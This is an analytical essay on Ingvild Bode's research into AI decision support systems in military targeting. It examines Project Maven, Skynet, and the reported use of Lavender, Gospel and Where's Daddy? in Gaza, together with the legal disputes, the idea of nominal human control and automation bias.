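# Ingvild Bode on AI decision support systems in military targeting and their reported use in Gaza

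## What decision support systems are and why Bode says they were overlooked

In military use, an AI decision support system (AI DSS) is software that uses machine learning to analyse data, make predictions or recommend actions to people making military decisions. These decisions range from managing spare parts and transport to choosing which building to bomb. The armed forces of the United States, Ukraine and Israel have reportedly used such software in targeting, the process of finding, checking, approving and striking targets and then assessing the result. Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations, and her colleagues argue that the debate about military AI focused on weapons that fire by themselves and overlooked software that helps people choose targets. Bode also doubts that having a person approve each target is enough, because someone can approve a target while exercising very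 little judgement.

Bode is Professor of International Relations at the University of Southern Denmark, where she directs the Center for War Studies. She recounts in the university's *Ingvild Bode* that she came to the subject through armed drones and their effect on how states use force. In August 2020 she started AutoNorms, a project funded by the European Research Council that studies how AI in weapons and targeting alters international norms, the shared understandings of appropriate conduct. The project's premise is that norms on the use of force change through what militaries routinely do as well as through treaties. In a profile by Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode gives the example of landmines, which armies used for decades before states negotiated conventions on them. In such a period, routine use can establish what seems normal.

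### From surveillance to strike

Targeting is a cycle involving many people at several levels of command. Political leaders set the overall aims, and commanders set an objective within them. Intelligence staff collect drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and location data. Analysts identify the objects or people shown and judge whether they have a military role. They track a candidate target to keep its position current, and they or other staff vet it by checking the identification and the grounds for attack. Planners choose a weapon and estimate its effects, including expected civilian harm. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. After a strike, staff assess the damage and use what they learn in the next round. Officers often summarize this cycle as the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, and much of the military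 interest in AI DSS comes from the hope of completing the loop faster than the enemy.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds the people who do this work. The principle of distinction requires them to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to civilians. A military's rules of engagement further specify when and against whom its troops may use force, and how much expected civilian harm is permitted.

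To apply any of these rules, a commander needs information gathered earlier. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss gives the example of electronic signals that point to a weapon's radar. The signals may lead analysts to order images of the site, which may show a large apartment complex nearby. If nobody orders the images, the commander assesses proportionality without knowing about the apartments.

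### What the software does

Militaries used computers for decision support long before machine learning. The older systems follow rules that a programmer wrote and always give the same output for the same input. A simple example is a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A machine-learning system extracts statistical patterns from large datasets, which makes it more adaptable but often leaves the user unable to see how it got from input to output.

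*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang 2024), the group's main report on the subject, sorts the systems into three types by what they are designed to do. One type, for description and analysis, collects, organises and presents data about past events. An example is MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir that Ukrainian forces use. It combines commercial satellite data, heat sensors and drone footage, and a user can ask to see a particular place at a particular time.

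Predictive systems use recorded data to estimate what is likely. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly took metadata from Pakistan's mobile phone network and scored people by how closely their calls and travel resembled those of couriers for terrorist organisations. Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, who ran Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, received a high score because meeting his contacts as a journalist gave him a "suspicious" pattern of calls and travel. Such scores reportedly informed drone strikes, though probably as one input among several.

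Prescriptive systems recommend what to do. When the British navy demonstrated its StormCloud network in 2022, the software identified objects on the ground and suggested which weapon to use against which target.

Many systems do more than one of these things. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in 2017, initially to sort drone video, of which the military had gathered more than four million hours by 2019. Its current interface shows the whole battlefield on one screen, with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around places that troops must not strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues classify it both as a descriptive system and as one that recommends targets. A technology chief at US Central Command told Bloomberg that the military had relied on Maven for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people had double-checked its recommendations.

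An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. A standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that can loiter over an area and dive into a radar. An AI DSS need not be connected to a weapon. It produces a map, a score or a recommendation, and a person has to act on it before a strike takes place. Militaries may well use both in the same operation, so the distinction matters less in practice than on paper. Still, the two raise different concerns. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that the human decision is too far from the strike in time, place and understanding. With decision support, a person is present at the moment of choice, and the concern is how much that person can contribute.

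Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support", along with "aid" and "assist", because these words imply that the software strengthens the human role, when in some cases it seems to weaken it. A system that offers an officer one option, or a short list, makes every other option harder to choose. The researchers keep the term "support" only because everyone else uses it. They also accept that quicker analysis could help commanders comply with the law, and they mention early warnings to civilians and mine clearance in Ukraine as uses that could reduce harm. They think whether a given system supports anyone should be judged case by case, which seems right.

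### The argument about neglect

They argue that the debate overlooked these systems because diplomats at the United Nations, chiefly in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems in Geneva, dealt with AI in the weapon, at the last step of targeting. Most targeting work happens before that step, they say, and choices made in the earlier work shape the strike even when a person approves it at the end. A debate about weapons alone therefore misses uses of AI that may matter more than autonomy in weapons.

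The description of the UN talks was accurate as of September 2024, when the research for it ended, and AutoNorms has a partial explanation for the state of the talks. According to CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the project's public report to its funder, some states excluded existing weapons with automated functions from the discussion because those weapons had human operators. That reasoning left little room for discussing decision support, which by definition involves a human decision.

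To show how much of the work comes earlier, the authors cite in a footnote an estimate that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. The estimate comes from a 2018 article by Merel Ekelhof in the *Naval War College Review* (Volume 71, Number 3), where she had already argued that analysis of human control should start from targeting practice. It predates most of the systems under discussion and does not measure how much of the work AI has taken over. It also does not measure influence, since a commander can refuse in a minute what analysts spent weeks preparing.

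The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that early choices shape the strike, which is hard to dispute. A commander who receives a list of forty buildings can remove some of them. She cannot easily ask about evidence that nobody collected, or notice that the software ranked the list on a poor proxy for military use. Nadibaidze and colleagues go further, using the researcher Arthur Holland Michel's phrase "cascading effect" to describe how even a system that schedules the transport of troops and weapons can indirectly influence the use of force. That stretches the argument too far, because nearly everything an army does eventually influences its use of force, and a regulator could do little with such a broad category. The argument is stronger for software that identifies, scores or ranks possible targets.

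Bode's theory of norms gives another reason why the neglect of decision support matters, which is that military practices can create norms even when diplomats don't discuss them. Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, objected that the debate treated autonomous weapons as a future problem, although autonomous technologies were already part of weapons and had shaped how states think about human control. Her clearest example is air defence. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, recounts that designers began automating these systems in the 1960s because low-flying anti-ship missiles left people too little time to react. Operators went from actively controlling the systems to supervising them, with little to do until they have to respond, often within seconds. About 89 states now operate some type of air defence system. Bode argues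 that by building and using the systems this way, states came to accept a reduced human role as adequate without ever deciding that it was. She expects decision support to do the same, with wider effects, because militaries can use it at many points in targeting, whereas they use a weapon only at the end.

### How much neglect is left

The UN position changed within weeks of the report's publication. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on military AI and its implications for international peace and security. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather views from governments, civil society, scientists and industry on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those areas include decision support, among many other uses. The request did not regulate any of these uses, but it extended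 the UN's work on military AI beyond autonomous weapons.

Bode's team conceded part of this in its 2025 reply to the request, AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, which described a move over the previous two to three years from AI in weapons towards a wider range of military decisions, especially in targeting. By that account, the shift began well before the group's own report on the neglect. Bode and Nadibaidze had already noted it in April 2024, in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*. They credited the "responsible AI" initiatives of the previous year with bringing decision support into view. These included a summit in The Hague, whose call to action more than 55 states supported, and a US political declaration, which 50 other states had endorsed by January 2024.

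In 2025 the team still made a narrower claim, that debate about how people interact with AI DSS remained under-developed, particularly in UN talks between governments. That claim holds up fairly well despite the resolution. Bode and Nadibaidze had found the responsible AI principles too vague to show what a sound human role would be, and the principles are not binding. In *Q&A*, an interview from summer 2025, Nadibaidze told Marijan that the governance debate had moved away from arms control and towards such voluntary measures. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers some outside support, finding that the organisational, procedural and human side of modern targeting has had far less attention. Even in 2024, "overlooked" was too strong for the debate as a whole, but it was fair for the formal UN talks and for the question of what the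 people in the process are able to do.

Bode's category is also open to objection. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another, and that critics should name the system they mean. For example, a facial recognition tool may misidentify people because of how they look, while a program that transcribes and summarises intercepted speech may flag a harmless local idiom as a threat. Within decision support, the paper distinguishes software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, because nominating targets lets people offload the decision about who might live or die. "AI DSS" covers both, so a critic could say that Bode draws conclusions about the whole category from its most alarming members.

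The division into description, prediction and prescription partly addresses this by separating failures that have little in common. Bloomberg reported that analysts in one US Army corps could identify a tank correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Maven, or 30 percent in cloud or snow. Better images might narrow that gap. They would not have helped Zaidan, because Skynet could have recorded his movements perfectly and still misinterpreted them, and there were too few known couriers to train the system on. The division also shows that the worry about human choice is most serious for systems that recommend, because these narrow the options a person considers.

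This classification is limited because it sorts systems by what their designers intended, and a hurried user can treat a score as an instruction. The difficulty shows in the paper's table, which lists Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants, under both description and "identification of potential targets", which is not one of the three types.

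Wood and colleagues' principle also supports Bode's call for a separate debate on decision support, since it holds that criticism of autonomous weapons does not carry over to these systems. But the principle applies to her own reasoning too. Bode (2025) extends to AI DSS a lesson from air defence and loitering munitions, that having a human in the loop does not guarantee the quality of human control. An air defence operator facing a missile has seconds, whereas an analyst compiling a target list may have days, colleagues to consult and other sources to check. The air defence case does not show that the analyst will fail to use them. Whether she does depends on how a military organises the work and how hard it presses for targets. By far the fullest public reporting on this comes from Israel's war in Gaza.

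## What was reported about Gaza and how Bode and her colleagues read it

The most detailed account of AI in Israel's targeting comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to produce targets. Fortune (2024) cautioned that it could not verify the story. Nadibaidze and colleagues take most of their material on Gaza from +972's reporting. They warn that it is hard to establish what part an AI DSS played in a particular strike without privileged access, and they treat the reports as signs of a trend.

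The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirms that two of the programs, Gospel and Lavender, exist, but disputes reports of what they do and how officers used them.

### From data to strike

The Israeli army had wanted to find more targets, faster, for years before the war. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that its chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, set up a division for this purpose in 2019, and that by 2022 he was saying the army found as many targets in a month as it once had in a year. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted some 240. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of its response. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) put the total at more than 22,000 by mid-December.

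Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other structures. The army describes it as a tool that combines data from separate databases and suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. Officers told +972 that staff went through its suggestions with a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Human Rights Watch's September 2024 assessment of the programs said the reported target categories included militants' family homes and "power targets", civilian structures that the army struck to shock people into pressuring Hamas.

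Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program searches surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar traits, and reportedly gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed wing. Officers set the score above which a person became a potential target. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The traits it lists include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

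Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning", in which developers label known militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The program therefore has no confirmed civilians to learn from. It can find people who resemble militants, but someone may resemble a militant because he is a militant's brother or works for the police. Abraham's sources reported such errors. They said Lavender flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A source who had worked with the data team said that the training data itself included civil defence workers.

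A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracks listed people through their phones and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. One source said he had added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. According to the later parts of Abraham's article, reprinted in full in TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024), hours could pass between an alert and the bombing. In one case the target was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force struck at 3 a.m., after he and his family had left. Two other families were in the building.

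The officers said software estimated how many civilians a strike would kill by taking the number of residents before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half had left, the software counted five people in a house that had held ten, even if displaced relatives had moved in.

Other evidence supports some of what Abraham's six sources said. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that rates people by their likeness to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems later described Lavender's scoring to The Washington Post and dated the program to 2020. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. It also found data that the army had apparently put online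 by mistake, with population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census. The data resembled what journalists had described, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm what it was for. The scoring is therefore fairly well established, but the claim that officers stopped checking the results depends almost entirely on Abraham's sources.

### The army's reply

The IDF (2024) responded on 18 June 2024 in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*. It said it was "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that the army uses them to break international law. It described Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and said a person's presence in it cannot be the sole basis for an attack. According to the IDF, an analyst identifies each target, an authorised intelligence officer approves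 it, and an operational commander weighs the expected civilian harm before deciding whether to strike. The statement does not mention scores or thresholds.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) argues that the army's and the officers' accounts are largely compatible. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the army correctly describes what the tools were designed for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure, when a research aid became a way of validating targets. Much of the army's statement supports this reading, because it sets out what procedures require and regulations permit. But the army also states as fact that an analyst always identifies the target. If, as the officers say, they only confirmed the person's sex, the army's claim is untrue in any ordinary sense of "identify", and the distinction between design and use does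 not resolve that conflict.

### What the Lavender figures amount to

Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, they said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found the program 90 percent accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. Officers only had to check that the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women, and a senior officer, B., said he spent 20 seconds on this check.

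If the 90 percent accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. Checking every name once, at 20 seconds each, would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending an hour on each name would have taken a hundred analysts more than six weeks of eight-hour days, without a day off.

The inputs are weak, however. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number of errors could be anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The length of the list also varied. B. said that it peaked at 37,000 and depended on the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. A lower threshold lets in weaker matches, so an accuracy rate measured at a higher one would probably overstate the longer list's accuracy.

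Abraham also leaves unclear what "accurate" meant. He writes in one place that the sample tested affiliation with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10 percent were not members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer on its payroll might count as correct by the first standard and as an error by the second. If the checkers used the looser standard, the list included more than 3,700 civilians, perhaps many more.

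None of these figures is a count of people the army attacked. A strike also required a location and an estimate of civilian harm within the permitted limit, and one source implied that the army spared junior targets in high-rise buildings because it did not want to use precise bombs on them. The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. One officer, E., said mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said that some weeks later the tracking lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, the strikes ended at about the time the army, by the other accounts, approved wholesale use of the lists, and Abraham does not resolve this discrepancy.

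The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., describing his own work. He said he did dozens of these checks a day, and sixty would take 20 minutes. His account suggests that the checks were short because the procedure required nothing more, rather than because he lacked time.

Nadibaidze and colleagues handle this evidence loosely. They write that personnel "initially" spent 20 seconds on each target, but B. said the checks were fuller at first and the 20-second ones came later. Their overview table calls Lavender's potential targets "double-checked by humans", although their text reports that cross-checking stopped after the sample. The table presents the army's version as fact on the point that matters most to the group's argument about human judgement.

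### Software, doctrine and rules of engagement

Bode and her colleagues mainly infer from Gaza that the destruction came from the way people and software worked together within a particular military culture, doctrine and set of orders, rather than from the software's outputs or technical characteristics. They are referring to the Dahiya Doctrine, which they describe as the deliberate use of disproportionate force, such as destroying a whole village that the army considers a source of rocket fire. They say it has characterised Israeli operations in Gaza since 2008. As earlier evidence they cite a UN finding that strikes on residential and other buildings in 2014 killed as many as 742 people in their homes, but their footnote leads to a UN report on Syria.

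The sources also described changes in the rules of engagement. In earlier wars, the army approved attacks on people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after an officer had confirmed their role and address and established when they were there. After 7 October, the sources said, it allowed such attacks on any member of Hamas's military wing. Two of them said it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, where it had previously permitted none. On several occasions it approved more than 100 for a battalion or brigade commander. For comparison, Abraham cites Peter Gersten, a US general in the campaign against Islamic State, who said the limit was typically zero for a low-level commander and was 30 for Osama bin Laden. The Israeli army denies applying such blanket permissions and says it assesses each target individually.

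If the officers' account is broadly right, the inference about joint causes is convincing. Under the old rules, the army would have authorised hardly any strikes on homes from a list of 37,000 junior militants. Under the new rules but without the software, it would soon have run out of names because, as B. explained, it had not routinely tracked junior members before the war. The army did not need Lavender's scoring for some of the worst strikes, such as the one on Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander. The officers said that the army approved about 300 civilian deaths to kill him.

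Other analysts come close to this view. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things are going wrong, the fault lies in the rules people set, not in malfunctioning machines. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the RUSI analyst Noah Sylvia argued that people were more likely creating the targets themselves, but the Lavender reporting led him to reconsider. He concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, also published by RUSI, that the army had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it, and that human choices alone were to blame for any failure to discriminate. His conclusion concerns responsibility and leaves open how much the software contributed to any such failure.

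Human Rights Watch gives the technology a larger role. It argues that the programs use faulty data and rough approximations, and that phone location is not accurate enough to place a particular person in a particular house. The wording of Nadibaidze and colleagues goes too far on this point. A program that assumes half the residents of a house have left will produce wrong numbers however carefully an officer reads them, and a tool that tracks a militant's phone will keep tracking it when his son is carrying it. People chose to rely on these methods, but the errors are still technical characteristics. Nadibaidze and colleagues needed only to say that such flaws do not explain the destruction on their own.

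Elliott's evidence of haste comes from before the army reportedly approved wholesale use of Lavender, so that approval cannot explain the haste. The air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time and doubts that they could have reviewed strikes diligently at that rate. By his figures, each lawyer had about 17 minutes per target, which is little for such a decision but far more than 20 seconds.

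The casualty figures that Nadibaidze and colleagues cite convey the scale of the war, but neither they nor any other public source shows how many people died in strikes that began with an AI recommendation. Their first figure is an "estimated civilian death toll" of 41,020 as of September 2024, from a UN summary. The UN was passing on the count kept by Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, so the number includes members of armed groups. Their second figure, 186,000, which they describe as a more realistic civilian toll, comes from a letter in *The Lancet* by Rasha Khatib, Martin McKee and Salim Yusuf. The letter took about 37,400 reported deaths and assumed four indirect deaths, from causes such as disease and lack of care, for each of them. The result is a projection of how many deaths the war might eventually cause, and it does not separate civilians from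 fighters either.

### The legal dispute

Nadibaidze and colleagues, citing the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, write that lawyers generally do not regard Gospel or Lavender as unlawful in themselves. The dispute is about how the army used them.

On distinction, Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population creates suspicion about people whom the law presumes to be civilians. The law sets no percentage of certainty that an attacker must reach, so a 10 percent error rate does not by itself prove a violation. Acting on a score alone is harder to defend, because attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target. One of Abraham's sources argued that war leaves no time to verify every junior militant. But a man asleep at home is seldom an urgent target, and Elliott answers that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October and that many of the first week's targets were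 probably not urgent.

A numerical limit on civilian deaths can be lawful under the principle of proportionality if a commander needs higher approval to exceed it and someone still weighs each strike below it. The officers allege that nobody weighed those strikes. One of them, A., said that the principle of proportionality did not exist in practice. The army says its procedures require a separate assessment for every strike and forbid approval by category.

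A former military lawyer named Cox, replying to Elliott, warned against inferring illegality from missing paperwork. He wrote that formal estimates of collateral damage are a matter of military policy, and that having a lawyer review every file is good practice but not legally required. He also thought Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily. The first two points are fair and weaken Elliott's argument based on the number of lawyers. But they don't address the officers' allegation that analysts, who did have to examine each target, checked only whether it was a man.

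The army holds the strike files and records of the analysts' work that could show who is right. Sylvia (2025) noted that it had still not allowed access to its systems. In its statement, last updated on 19 October 2026, the army still says that a human analyst assesses the intelligence on every target before anyone proposes a strike.

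## How a person can approve targets without judging them

Bode's doubts about human approval rest on the idea of human agency, which Nadibaidze and colleagues define as the capacity to understand a situation, make a deliberate decision about it and act on that decision in a way that leaves someone responsible. An officer who clicks "accept" without knowing why a building is on the list has acted and may be held responsible, but she has not understood the situation or deliberated about it.

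### From air defence to nominal control

The idea goes back to Bode's work on air defence with Tom Watts. Their *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft.

One example is the Patriot, a US missile system that destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members. These were two of the system's 11 engagements in the operation. The software misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq, and the US Army already knew that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training.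 The army was so confident in the automatic mode that it had cut training and staffed the system with less experienced people.

US law already required an "affirmative human decision" before such a system used lethal force. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, thought that little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" would satisfy this requirement in practice. Bode and Watts concluded that an operator must know how the system picks targets and where it fails, understand what is happening around her, and be able to question its output, but the Patriot crew could do very little of this.

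The 2024 report applied the argument to decision support and called it "distributed agency", a term Bode developed in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025). She argues that a person who makes a decision with software shares agency over it with the machine. The software lets an analyst find patterns in more data than a person could read, but it leaves out context needed to interpret them. Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human judgement to those that give more weight to the machine's output. She criticises British and American military thinking for assuming that an army can give people and machines the tasks each does best and get the sum of their strengths. Handing a task to a machine changes the person's remaining job, as it did for air defence operators, and people who only supervise tend to become less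 vigilant.

The spectrum has no scale, so two observers could place the same approval at different points on it. Bode also borrows from actor-network theory, which treats objects as participants in action, and she writes of "machine agency". She doesn't need the phrase for her argument, because software can shape a decision without being an agent. She also accepts that the law can hold only people to account.

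Bode's latest formulation, from remarks at UN exchanges in Geneva in June, is her most usable. She described "nominal human control" as a situation in which people appear to perform important legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so (Bode, 2026). An inspector could check all three by asking how many minutes an officer had, what she could see and what else she was doing. But in the same remarks, Bode defined agency as the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes. An officer who clicks "accept" fully meets that definition, so Bode's 2024 wording, which includes understanding and deliberation, serves the argument better.

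### What goes wrong at the screen

In Project Maven, an officer sees yellow boxes marking potential targets and blue boxes marking places not to strike. The boxes are based on satellite images, drone video, infrared readings and location data, which she may never open.

The user may simply assume that a yellow box is correct. Automation bias includes both failing to look for evidence that contradicts the machine and following the machine despite seeing such evidence. Nadibaidze and colleagues think over-trust is especially likely when the output matches what the user already believes. The Patriot case shows how an organisation can train people to over-trust a system. But Bode (2024) acknowledges in *Falling under the radar* that most of the research on automation bias comes from fields such as medicine and aviation.

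Even an officer who opens the file has usually seen the recommendation first, and may be influenced by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or judgement one meets. An analyst who would have put a man's likelihood of being a militant at 40 percent might say 70 after seeing a score of 85. Psychologists have documented the effect since the 1970s, mostly in experiments that ask people for numerical estimates, so its size in target vetting has to be inferred.

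The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, whom Nadibaidze and colleagues quote, also point to a bias towards action, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. A queue of proposed targets encourages this, because approving a target deals with it, while holding one back leaves a possible threat in place. The evidence offered for this bias is thin, and there is another possible explanation. Some officers in Israel felt that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced, and that incentive would lead to the same behaviour.

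Time pressure is easier to observe. Vitaliy Goncharuk, writing on Ukraine's use of military AI, reports that two to five seconds pass between identifying a target and engaging it, so human approval risks becoming a formality. This description fits very fast engagements, but not most planned strikes.

The screen also narrows her options, and Nadibaidze and colleagues suggest that even the colours of an interface may matter. A missing blue box is probably more dangerous, because an officer could take it as clearance when it means only that nobody entered the site in the database.

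Linking several systems makes errors harder to trace. One program identifies an object, another tracks it and a third estimates the damage from a strike, but the officer sees only the final result. If each program is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, all three are right about 73 percent of the time. Two programs may also seem to confirm each other when both use the same faulty source.

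An air defence case shows how information from a network can prime someone to misread a screen. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752. According to the Iranian commander whom Bode and Watts quote, the air defence network had repeatedly warned the crew of incoming cruise missiles, and the operator mistook the airliner for one. He had about ten seconds to decide, and his request for authorisation did not get through. As far as is known, no AI recommendation was involved, so the case supports the point about networks but provides little evidence about machine learning.

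### Bias in the data

The remaining problem is bias, which begins long before anyone uses the system. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) distinguishes bias that already exists in society and its records, bias that comes from the technical design, and bias that emerges when people use the system. Bias can enter when developers assemble the data or build the software, and when officers use the system or review it afterwards.

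The officer sees a label or a score but not the assumption behind it. Bode and Bhila imagine developers who treat every devout Muslim as "extreme", and a program that repeatedly flags people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood. If nobody corrects the results, they become data for the next round and increase the suspicion of these people. Users may also pick up the bias and keep applying it after they stop using the software.

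The military evidence for this is mostly hypothetical, partly because armies don't publish their training data. Bode and Bhila point out that Maven was first built to help label data for the campaign against Islamic State, so its developers had particular groups in mind. They give this as a reason for scrutiny, but no example of Maven misidentifying someone as a result. Bode's civilian example is the Gender Shades study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which the worst program misclassified about a third of dark-skinned women. She describes this as a failure to recognise faces, but the programs were classifying people's sex from photographs, which is quite different from deciding whether someone is a combatant.

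Bias could also lead to civilians being seen as threats or not being seen at all, according to *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. An officer can question a wrong label, but nothing on the screen prompts her to look for a family that the software missed.

### What Maven's figures show

Bloomberg published the best-known figures on approval in early 2024. A senior US targeting expert said he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of 120. Bloomberg described him agreeing with the software in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

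Nadibaidze and colleagues say that such reports raise serious doubts about the quality of human agency. They do, but the comparison doesn't show how he used the other 75 seconds before Maven. Maven reduced his scrutiny if he had spent them reading intelligence, but may not have if he had spent them copying coordinates from one program to another. Colleagues may also have examined the targets before they reached him. And if two minutes is too short to judge a target, the problem existed before Maven.

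The same reporting gave the tank-recognition rates mentioned earlier, 84 percent for analysts and 60 percent for Maven. Frank Whitworth, then director of the US agency that manages much of Maven, said in May 2024 that Maven's models met or exceeded human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The two accounts may refer to different models or tasks. The 60 percent figure also doesn't separate tanks that Maven overlooked from tanks it mistook for other things, and it doesn't measure how often Maven mistook other things for tanks. The officer is asked to approve only objects that the software has marked as targets, so these rates don't show how many bad targets she would have to catch. They are also too old to represent the current system's performance.

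In 2026 the US military reportedly used Maven in its campaign against Iran, in which it struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about 42 an hour, roughly half of what the officer in 2024 said he could approve by himself. The Israeli air force announced a slightly lower rate, 36 an hour, for its first 100 hours in Gaza. The total doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners can prepare and vet a campaign's opening list months ahead, and the software may have helped with some targets far more than others. The pace in later weeks, when staff had to find new targets during the fighting, would be a better test.

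Maven's use in the campaign also does not explain the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. A school can end up on a target list because a program misread an image, an analyst relied on an old file, or a planner entered the wrong location. To show that AI played a role, investigators would need evidence of what the software produced for that strike and what the people involved did with it. The speed of the campaign is a reason to look for that evidence, but it does not show that AI played a role.

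### How strong the psychology is

The experiment closest to a military task is in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024). Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten timed rounds with partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, participants saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

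People switched their answer 23 percent of the time, but they had reason to switch only when a recommendation contradicted their first answer. If right and wrong recommendations were equally common, about half would have contradicted the participant, whatever her skill, and people would have switched in nearly half of those cases. Some switches corrected a wrong answer, so the figure measures reliance and only partly measures bias.

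The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and 16 percent among those with the most. A human analyst persuaded more people than an AI when both had been thoroughly tested, but fewer when both were still in testing. These results do not fit well with Bode and Bhila's explanation that people defer because a machine seems more reliable, since people in this experiment deferred to human advisers as well as to AI.

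Horowitz and Kahn argue that members of the public are a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, but people trained for the job may well defer less to AI. In their experiment, participants who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Participants also gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the box first. The experiment therefore could not detect anchoring of that kind and may understate deference.

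A 2025 systematic review covered 35 peer-reviewed studies of automation bias in work with AI, from psychology, human factors engineering and related fields. It found that too much trust and too little attention only partly explained the bias. Expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort needed to check an answer also mattered, and explanations of an AI's output could increase misplaced trust if they were too technical or too simple. The review is evidence that the bias occurs in many kinds of work, but it gives no single rate that could be applied to target approval.

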